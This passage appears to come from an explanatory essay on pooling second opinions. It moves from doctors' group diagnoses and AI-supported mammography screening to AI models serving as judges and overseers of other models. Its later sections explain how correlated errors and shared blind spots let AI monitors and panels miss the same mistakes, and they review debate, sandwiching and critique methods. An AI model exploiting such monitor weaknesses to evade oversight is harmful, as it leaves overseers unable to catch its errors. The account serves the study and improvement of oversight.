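The researchers gave each person's first diagnosis one point, the second half a point, the third a third of a point, and so on. They added up the points and counted the group as right if the correct diagnosis was among the top three. Suppose three doctors see a breathless patient who has a blood clot in the lung. One lists pneumonia, then a clot, then heart failure. Another lists heart failure, then a clot, and the last lists asthma, then a clot. The group ranks the clot first with 1.5 points, although none of the doctors did, while heart failure gets 1.33 and pneumonia and asthma get 1 each.

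One person was right in 62.5% of cases. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *The doctors will see you now*, pairs were right in 75.1%, groups of five in about 80% and groups of nine in 85.6%. The second person raised accuracy by more than the next three combined, and those three raised it by about as much as the last four.

Barnett and colleagues also picked out 166 cases that a specialist in the relevant field had tried to solve, such as a heart case seen by a cardiologist. The specialists were right 66.3% of the time, while pairs of people from other fields were right 77.7% of the time and groups of nine were right 85.5% of the time.

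This is the most direct evidence in favour of replacing an expert, but specialist expertise made little difference on these cases. A single non-specialist was right 63.9% of the time, only 2.4 percentage points below the specialists, and fully qualified senior doctors did no better than doctors still in training. The comparison therefore cannot show how a group would do on problems where expertise makes a large difference.

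The written cases also left out some of a specialist's work, because someone had already examined the patient, chosen the tests and decided which facts to mention. In a real clinic, a cardiologist may do better mainly by ordering the right test. If nobody in a group thought of that test, pooling their answers would not reveal its result.

The scoring may have helped the groups too. A doctor who wrote down a single diagnosis had one chance to be right, whereas a group almost always had three. This can't explain the whole benefit, because groups of nine still beat individuals by 19.7 percentage points when the researchers used only each person's first choice and the group's top answer.

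### When the best doctor beats the group

An average doctor is a fairly easy standard to beat. Kurvers and colleagues asked in 2016 when a group does better than its best member. According to the Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses*, they formed groups of different sizes using more than 20,000 diagnoses that more than 140 doctors had made in earlier studies of breast and skin cancer. They tried two rules for combining the doctors' answers. The majority rule takes the diagnosis that most members gave, and the other takes the most confident member's diagnosis.

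Under both rules, groups could beat their best member only if the members were about equally accurate. Otherwise, the best doctor alone was more accurate. This held for groups of different sizes and for best members of different skill levels.

Condorcet's theorem assumes equally skilled voters, but the same arithmetic works when their skills differ. Suppose three doctors err independently and the best is right 90% of the time. If the other two are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 93% of the time. If they are each right 75% of the time, the majority is exactly as accurate as the best doctor alone. If they are each right only 70% of the time, the majority's accuracy falls to about 87%, because the two weaker doctors too often outvote the best one.

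*Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* found the same pattern in X-rays and MRI scans of the lower spine, and concluded that pooling readers' answers is better when nobody knows how accurate each reader is, since the group is more accurate than its average member. A hospital that has measured each reader's accuracy can do better by choosing readers of similar ability, or by relying on one who is much more accurate than the others.

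The rule for combining diagnoses also affects accuracy. When two doctors disagree, a majority vote cannot settle the matter, but choosing the more confident doctor's answer can. This is useful only if doctors tend to be more confident when they are right. Blanchard et al. (2024), in *Collective intelligence increases diagnostic accuracy in a general practice setting*, pooled the diagnoses of three to nine general practitioners. Counting every vote equally improved accuracy considerably, while taking the most confident doctor's answer improved it only slightly.

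Pooling can also reduce missed cases and false alarms at the same time. In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015) combined radiologists' separate readings of mammograms by majority and by quorum, which calls a woman back if enough readers recommend it. Compared with single radiologists, the groups called back more of the women who had cancer and fewer of those who did not. This is consistent with the earlier calculation in which two out of three supervisors had to agree before stopping a machine.

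### Mixed groups of physicians and AI models

If groups do better when their members make different mistakes, adding an AI model might help more than adding another doctor. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, tested this on 2,133 cases from the same online platform, with 40,762 lists of diagnoses from physicians. They asked five language models (Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.0, Mistral Large and Llama 2) to list the five most likely diagnoses for each case.

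The researchers combined up to five physicians with either one model or all five models. They awarded the same points for each rank as the 2019 study, but multiplied them by a weight based on past accuracy. They set the weights using one fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest. Each model had its own weight, but the physicians shared one because many had solved only a few cases. Software matched every answer to a standard medical dictionary so that different names for the same disease counted as one diagnosis.

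Four of the five models did better than the average physician, and the five combined did better than 85% of the physicians. Adding a single physician still improved every model. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician.

Physicians and models often missed different cases, which explains this result. A single physician failed to list the correct diagnosis in 49% of cases, and the models failed in 34% to 54%. When a model failed, a single physician listed it in 30% to 38% of cases, and a group of five physicians did so in 55% to 65%. The models also agreed with one another more than with physicians, especially when they were wrong, so another model was more likely than a physician to repeat a model's mistake.

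The next table uses these figures to estimate how much the misses overlapped. The strongest model is the one that missed fewest cases.

| Who gave a diagnosis | Cases where the correct answer was missing | Expected if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|
| One physician | 49% | |
| Five physicians, pooled | 22% | 3% |
| Strongest model | 34% | |
| One physician and the strongest model | About 24% | 17% |
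| Five physicians and the strongest model | About 15% | 7% |

The last two rows cover cases where both the physicians' list and the model's lacked the correct answer. Their misses were far from independent, probably because some cases are hard for everyone. Pooling can also push a correct answer off the group's list if only one member suggested it, which would account for part of the 22%. Even so, one physician with the strongest model left almost as few cases unsolved as five physicians did.

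Zöller and colleagues warn that the benefit in practice may be smaller. The platform's editors choose cases for their teaching value, which may leave out very common and very rare ones. The models are also several generations old. Adding people helped the weakest model most and the strongest model least, so a physician would probably add less to a current model. A physician could still help if they and the model made different mistakes.

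### The Swedish mammography trial

Written cases show what pooling can do under good conditions, but nobody treats a patient based on the result. Breast screening provides evidence from real patients. *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* (Gommers, 2026) describes the Dutch system, in which two radiologists independently read each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. If they disagree, one of them looks again, and a third radiologist may make the final decision.

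This arrangement still misses about a quarter of the breast cancers in women who attend screening in the Netherlands. Many of these become interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next round and tend to be more dangerous than cancers found at screening. Some grow quickly or are invisible on the mammogram, and experts looking back at the images judge that radiologists missed only 14% to 35% of interval cancers. Better reading could therefore catch at most about a third of them at screening.

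Gommers notes that cancers are also easier to miss because they are rare. Double reading needs twice as many radiologists as single reading, and *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that several countries struggle to find enough.

The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether an AI system could take over part of the second radiologist's work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as usual. In the other, an AI system first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

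The final results appeared in January 2026, after two years of follow-up. The last three rows of the table below come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues. The detection rates come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel.

| Measure | AI and one or two radiologists | Two radiologists |
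|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening found, out of all those found at screening or in the interval afterwards. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists correctly cleared. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so about 15 in every 1,000 women without cancer had a false alarm.

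Radiologists' workload in reading mammograms fell by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. If workload means the number of readings, about 12% of mammograms in the AI group went to two radiologists and the other 88% to one. The hospitals reserved second readings for the women at highest risk.

### How strong the trial's evidence is

Lund University announced 12% fewer interval cancers with the AI-supported method, 82 compared with 93. The trial was designed to show non-inferiority, meaning that the new method was not worse than the old one by more than a set margin, in this case 20%. The plausible range ran from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the AI-supported method narrowly passed. The reduction could be due to chance, so the trial did not establish that the method prevents interval cancers.

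The improvement in sensitivity is less likely to be due to chance, but it also needs careful interpretation. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other group, a difference of 76. The AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, so the roughly 65 extra cancers in the AI group need an explanation.

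Chance may account for some of them. Others may be cancers that the usual method would have found at the next screening round, in which case the women gained from earlier treatment. Others may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused harm. Leaving out all 65 lowers sensitivity in the AI group to about 77%, which removes roughly half of the improvement.

The expert panel thought a real benefit more likely than overdiagnosis, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The next screening round would help settle the question, because radiologists should find fewer cancers in the AI group if the AI system had mainly brought diagnoses forward.

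In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, the radiologists could not see the AI system's results when they read the mammograms, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. A mammogram went to a joint discussion if the system gave it a high score, even if neither radiologist had been concerned. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports that one radiologist and the AI system found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists. The system could thus replace the second radiologist without reducing the number of cancers found, even though it did not help the first radiologist read the mammograms.

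### Older computer aids

Long before these trials, radiologists used computer-aided detection (CAD), which dates from the 1990s and marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for them to consider. Physics World's *Artificial intelligence versus 101 radiologists* reports that newer systems improve on CAD by using deep learning, in which software learns from many examples what a cancer looks like. One such system matched the accuracy of 101 radiologists over more than 28,000 readings. It did better than most of them individually, but worse than the best.

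The Swedish MASAI trial changed both the computer's role and how accurately it read mammograms. A mark on an image helps only if the radiologist judges it correctly, and false marks take time to dismiss. The MASAI system also made marks, but it gave each mammogram a risk score that determined how many radiologists would read it. Radiologists could ignore a mark, but a mammogram that scored 10 went to a second reader whatever the first one thought.

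An AI system's marks can also mislead radiologists. *Human-AI collaboration in large language model-assisted brain MRI differential diagnosis* cites an experiment in which wrong suggestions from an AI system influenced experienced and inexperienced readers of mammograms alike, so radiologists are open to automation bias, just as professional pilots were. In MASAI, the radiologists could see the system's marks throughout, so the results include any harm from such errors, and overall detection still rose.

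### Why some second opinions helped more than others

The most obvious difference between the nurses and the pooled doctors is that the doctors answered separately. The first nurse usually told the second what to expect, so the second could easily repeat the first's mistake. MASAI falls between these cases. The AI system scored each mammogram before any radiologists saw it. It was unaffected by their errors, but its score and marks could influence their readings. This resembles a primed check, and it may have worked because the AI system noticed things that radiologists tend to overlook. A second nurse with the same training, looking at the same syringe, is less likely to notice what the first missed.

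Separate answers are of little use unless a disagreement leads to some action. In the pooling studies, a computer added up the points, so nobody could defer to a senior colleague or talk the others out of a correct answer. In breast screening, a disagreement leads to another look. A nurse who disagrees about a medicine, however, has to challenge a colleague face to face, often on a busy ward.

A 2024 trial with 50 doctors shows that people can lose most of the benefit of a second opinion when they combine the answers themselves. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that doctors who could consult a language model scored 76% on written cases, and those who could not scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. A fixed rule would at least have counted the model's answer, although in the pooling studies no doctor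 had to accept the pooled result or act on it.

It also matters whether anyone learns the right answer later. The diagnosis platform tells participants at once whether they were right, and two years of follow-up reveal many of the cancers a screening programme missed. Managers can use such records to give accurate readers more weight, pair readers of similar skill, or drop a check that adds nothing. On the Sydney wards, counting the errors took seven observers and a reviewer. Without them, the hospital would have known that nurses nearly always found a second person to check, but not that the checks made little difference.

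MASAI is strong evidence that one expert and a machine can replace two experts for most mammograms. At least one radiologist still read every image and decided whether to recall the woman, so the trial did not test screening without an expert. AJMC's *AI-Supported Mammography Caught More Cancers During Screening* (2026) likewise describes the system as reducing radiologists' workload without replacing them. If the number of radiologists stays the same, each will read 44% fewer screening mammograms, and their skills could eventually fade, as Bainbridge argued skills do without use. The trial's two years of patient follow-up cannot show whether this is happening.

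## Tests of AI models as overseers and as helpers of human overseers

In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program from the same specification, and the machine accepts the output that most versions produce. Engineers hoped this would make software safer, and estimates of the benefit assumed that the versions would fail independently. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption.

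Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* describes 27 versions of a small missile-defence program, written by students at two American universities. The researchers ran each version on a million test cases. The average version failed on about seven cases in 10,000, and six never failed. Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with the roughly 126 expected if their failures had been independent.

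Some of the students had made the same mistake, and others had made different mistakes that showed up on the same awkward inputs. A later analysis of the faults concluded that small changes, such as using a different programming language for each version, would probably not have helped much.

Supporters of N-version programming, including its developers at the University of California, Los Angeles, objected that the students had not followed the method's strict procedures. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested only the assumption of independence and had not called the method useless. In their data, three versions voting together still failed much less often than the average single version.

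### How alike the mistakes of AI models are

Developers now use AI models to grade other models' answers, filter training data and monitor systems as they run. A panel of models from different companies resembles a set of separate programming teams, though the companies train their models in similar ways and on much of the same text.

This overlap is hard to measure because two good models will agree on most questions simply by being right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures agreement only on multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree on a third of these questions. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs agreed on 60%. Among 349 models on another, where most questions had ten options, pairs agreed on 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance.

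When two models both answered a question wrongly, they were more likely to choose the same wrong answer if they were more accurate. Kim and colleagues estimate that, on the first leaderboard, two models of average accuracy from different companies did so about 60% of the time. For two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure was about 74%. Coming from the same company added only about two percentage points.

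Part of this trend may come from the test questions. Strong models answer the easy ones correctly, so the answers still marked wrong are on questions with a tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key. A tempting option can fool every member of a panel, while a faulty key only makes correct answers look like shared mistakes.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used all the questions and subtracted the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Their measure is

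(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 81% of the questions and both would pick the same wrong option on about 0.3%, so they would agree on 81.3%. If they actually agree on 88%, their similarity is (88 − 81.3)/(100 − 81.3), or about 0.36. A score of 0 means they agree as often as independent models would, and 1 means they always agree.

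The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to each option. One model might favour option A by 51% to 49% and another favour option B by the same margin. Counting only their final answers would make them seem to disagree completely, although their probabilities barely differ.

Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. They asked nine models to mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, 51% to 41%.

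Shared mistakes can produce this favouritism even when a judge has no preference for related models. A judge that gets a question wrong will accept the same wrong answer from another model. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves for this reason. The judges also underrated more accurate models, because they marked some correct answers as wrong. This underrating matters more as models improve, since a weaker supervisor will sometimes reject good work.

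### Panels of AI judges

Kohli's nine AI judges, which were worth about two independent votes, came from seven model families. They each labelled 1,000 items from each of three collections of language puzzles. In two collections, the judge decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, it picks the better of two explanations for a short series of events. A hundred people had already answered each item, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct.

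The table compares these panels with the best single model, and adds a test on Colombian law by Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*

| Test | Number of models | Best single model | Majority of the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: sentence pairs, first collection | 9 | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Kohli: sentence pairs, second collection | 9 | 84.2% | 77.7% |
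| Kohli: choice of explanation | 9 | 91.2% | 88.7% |
| Manrique and colleagues: Colombian law | 15 | 90.5% | 84.3% |

On the first collection, nine models with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94% accuracy, even allowing for some items being harder than others. All nine were wrong together on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas the expected number with independent errors was less than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven, so unanimity was weaker evidence of a correct answer than it appeared.

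Kohli tried to improve the panel's accuracy by giving better judges more weight and by using statistical methods to estimate each judge's reliability. With access to the correct answers, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and an equivalent panel of independent judges. Adding judges also helped little. The last four of the nine together added only about a fifth of an independent vote. Human annotators as a group were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, but this comparison favored them because the correct answer was defined as the one most people gave.

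The panels did beat their average member. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on the first collection, 4.5 percentage points below their majority vote. The 15 models in the Colombian test averaged about 75%, and their majority vote did better than 11 of them. As with the doctors reading spinal scans, a panel is the safer choice when there are no past scores for picking the best member. Scores from a different task may not be enough to pick it, because the best judge on Kohli's first collection was a Qwen model and the best on the second was a Claude model.

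The Colombian test used 305 questions with four options each. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, and Manrique and colleagues concluded that the models collectively contained the knowledge needed to answer the questions but that voting could not recover it. The 98.4% figure is weak evidence for this, because at least one of fifteen people guessing at random would be right on 98.7% of such questions.

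The models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, which is better evidence of shared error. Some of these questions were unfair. A few asked about a document that the models had not received, and one contained the option "thirty percent (10%)". Unequal skill also made the majority vote less accurate, as it did when Kurvers and colleagues pooled doctors' diagnoses. The two weakest models were right on only 58% of questions, but their votes counted as much as those of the best. A vote among the four strongest might have been more accurate, although those four also gave the most similar answers.

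A manager might ask for a second opinion only when the first judge is unsure, instead of holding a vote. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested this with two kinds of judge. One was a chatbot-style language model, which can reason before it answers. The other was a "decision model", which returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes nothing. Both kinds marked essays, conversations and exam answers that people had already marked.

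A decision model called Jev and the language models often made the same mistakes. When Jev was most confident and wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if their errors had been independent. Passing Jev's doubtful cases to a language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even when the researchers used the human marks to decide which cases to pass on. This did save money, because the language models cost at least 16 times as much as Jev.

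### When a mixed panel helps

Some panels have been more accurate than any of their members. *SynthAVE* (2026) found this for a panel of 21 AI judges that checked product descriptions for online shops, even though the judges were worth only about 2.6 votes by Kohli's formula. The judges were made by combining several models with different instructions. The average correlation between errors was 0.53 for judges from the same model family and 0.34 for judges from different families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new set of instructions.

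Mixing model families can also protect against favouritism. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) compared panels that chose the better of two models' answers. When one judge came from the same family as one of those models, the panel disagreed with a balanced panel of four about the winner in 18.5% of comparisons. A panel drawn entirely from the Gemma family disagreed with the balanced panel in 58.3%.

A more diverse panel of judges is not necessarily better. *JudgeMoE* (2026) selected two Gemma models and one Qwen model from six candidates. A panel required to include three different families did worse. Requiring diversity may mean accepting a less accurate judge.

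Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this trade-off. Suppose two models each decide whether a claim is true. The chance that both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts and r is the correlation between their errors. The first part is what independent models would do, and the second is the extra overlap.

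If each of two models accepts 20% of false claims and the correlation between their errors is 0.36, both accept 9.8% of them. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but using models that each accept 15% of false claims reduces it to 6.8%, so in this case lowering the error rate helps more than lowering the correlation.

Gorbett and colleagues got similar results with 15 models from five families. They used two kinds of simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one kind, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other kind, the correlation also fell, but the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

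Independence matters more when the supervisors are very accurate. If two models each accept only 1% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false claim about once in 10,000. A correlation of 0.36 between their errors raises this to about 37 in 10,000, and a correlation of 0.26 raises it to about 27. Nearly all of that risk comes from the correlation. The models in Gorbett and colleagues' study were not that accurate, so the results do not show that variety is unimportant for a highly reliable machine.

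A weaker supervisor can also be useful because it knows different things. Goel and colleagues trained strong models on labels written by weaker ones, and the strong models improved most on tasks where they differed most from the weaker models. The mixed groups of physicians and AI models that outperformed either alone are a similar case.

### Sandwiching

The panels above replace human judges with AI ones. AI help might instead allow ordinary people to judge what only experts could judge before. Researchers test this with a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. The name refers to the model's ability at the task, which falls between that of the non-experts and that of the experts.

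The non-experts first try to get good answers using the model, without help from the experts. The experts then mark the results. The test compares the scores of non-experts alone, non-experts with the model, and experts. If these were 60%, 81% and 90%, the model's help would have closed 70% of the gap. The comparison must also include the model's own score. If the model alone also reaches 81%, the non-experts may just be copying its answers, which is automation bias and adds no supervision.

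In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues ran an early version of the test. People answered exam questions and questions about long texts that they had little time to read, while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. They did substantially better with the assistant than alone, and also better than the assistant alone, so they must have corrected or filtered out some of its mistakes.

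The test relies on experts who can mark the answers. A developer can use it to find a method of supervision that works on today's problems, then apply the method where no expert exists. The developer must assume that the method will still work there, because the test cannot be used to check this.

### Debate

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers and a less knowledgeable judge decides between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that defending a lie would be harder than exposing one, so that a judge who could not find the flaw in an argument could still recognise it once an opponent pointed it out.

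Two copies of the same model on a panel will usually give the same answer, and nobody will notice if it is wrong. Debate addresses this silent agreement by requiring one copy to attack the answer. But that copy can only point out flaws that the model is able to find, so a gap in the model's knowledge remains a common-mode failure.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues showed people one argument for each of two answers, and the arguments did not make them more accurate. Longer exchanges worked better in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), in which Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about a story that the judge could not read. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after questioning a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer.

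Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with AI models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges who had not read the story were right 60% of the time without help and 88% of the time after a debate. People who could read the stories had scored 93.5% on the larger set that the questions came from. The comparison is rough because the questions differed, but debate seems to have closed most of the gap between judges who had not read the story and people who could.

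The "experts" in these tests were people or models that had read the story. The judges had not read it, but they could understand the passages that debaters quoted to them. A non-expert supervising a reactor, by contrast, may see every reading and still not know what the readings mean. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues tested both situations with AI models as judges. Debate beat a single adviser on every task. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but gave mixed results when everyone had the same information.

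In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues asked people who already had opinions about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it after hearing from AI advisers. Those who heard a debate were about 10% more accurate than those who heard one adviser. The improvement was 15.2% among people with mainstream beliefs and 4.7% among sceptics. Supervisors who start with the same wrong belief may therefore keep some of it even after hearing the same good argument.

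### Written critiques

An AI model can also list problems and leave the decision to a person. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues found that people noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's criticisms. They still had to decide whether each criticism was fair, but that is usually easier than spotting the flaw unprompted.

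McAleese and colleagues extended the method to computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Their critic models caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code, but also reported bugs that did not exist. A contractor working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone, with fewer false reports.

Critiques are most useful to people who can tell which ones to ignore. The contractors could do this because they understood code. Someone who cannot program would have no good way to tell that a reported bug was imaginary, and might make a correct program worse by trying to fix it.

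### Choosing between research proposals

Most of these tests use questions whose answers are known, but supervision matters most when nobody knows the right answer, as when a laboratory has to decide which safety research to fund before anyone has done it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can make such choices the way experienced researchers do.

The study used a Claude model to write proposals for research on AI safety. Four researchers scored each group of proposals from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. They also recorded their confidence. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared one pair's preferences with the scores from the other pair, who had not taken part in the same discussion.

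Researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time before the discussion, not far above guessing. Agreement was 68% among preferences they still held strongly afterwards, though part of this increase came from leaving out the doubtful cases. Some of the original disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because someone had misread a proposal, a mistake that any careful colleague could correct.

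For the final test, the researchers kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs. Agreement on these pairs was an estimated 77%. The estimate uses a different person's score for each proposal in a pair, which makes agreement less likely. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues found that the other models scored within two standard deviations of chance. Because the test had only 92 pairs, even the best score is weak evidence of skill. Someone choosing by coin toss would reach 60% about 4% of the time, and at least one of a dozen such people would do so more than a third of the time.

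Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how closely each proposal stuck to it. Readers who commented on the LessWrong post of *TASTE* thought the test didn't make full use of either the researchers or the models. One reader estimated that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal. Fable 5 wrote little before answering and could not search the web. Commenters also asked whether models would improve if they could discuss the proposals with one another, as the researchers had.

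Two of the models that scored near chance, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were among the strongest on general tests of carrying out tasks autonomously. Skill at such tasks evidently does not guarantee skill at predicting what experienced researchers prefer.

Models also approve too much unsound work. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested them on 327 research proposals that experts had rated for soundness. On average, the models correctly identified 91% of the sound proposals but only 35% of the unsound ones. Instructions to be much harsher raised the share of unsound proposals they caught to 85%, but their overall score rose only from 49% to 57%, so they must also have rejected many sound proposals. The harsher instructions mostly made the models reject more proposals and only slightly improved their ability to tell sound ones from unsound ones.

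A high score on TASTE would show that a model agrees with experts, and the experts could be wrong. Nobody has carried out the proposed projects to see which were worth doing. If researchers share a blind spot, a model that copies their judgement perfectly will have it too.

### Finding shared mistakes without an answer key

Afrin and Shihab proved that judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. They also describe a related problem in measuring such errors. When researchers don't have a true answer, they often use one trusted judge as the standard. If that judge is wrong about an item, a panel that got it right will look exactly as if its members shared an error.

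Their remedy is to use two standards whose errors are unrelated, such as a computer check and a separate judge. One standard's mistakes will not affect the comparison with the other, so an error that shows up in both comparisons is probably the panel's. This is most convincing when the two standards work in very different ways, since using two related AI models would bring back the original problem.

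Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared mistakes without knowing the correct answers. They give each model two claims that cannot both be true, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about at least one. If two models each accept both, they must share a mistake.

Suppose two models see 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim. The check proves that the shared error rate is at least 6%, though it is 10%. It misses the other four pairs because at least one model rejected the true claim, and the check can't distinguish a model that accepts only the false claim from one that accepts only the true claim.

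When the researchers applied the check to the models' written answers, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Without an answer key, the researchers could use the check to prove an error rate of at least 11%. The check works less well on models that have learned to answer such pairs consistently, because these models seldom contradict themselves even when they are wrong.
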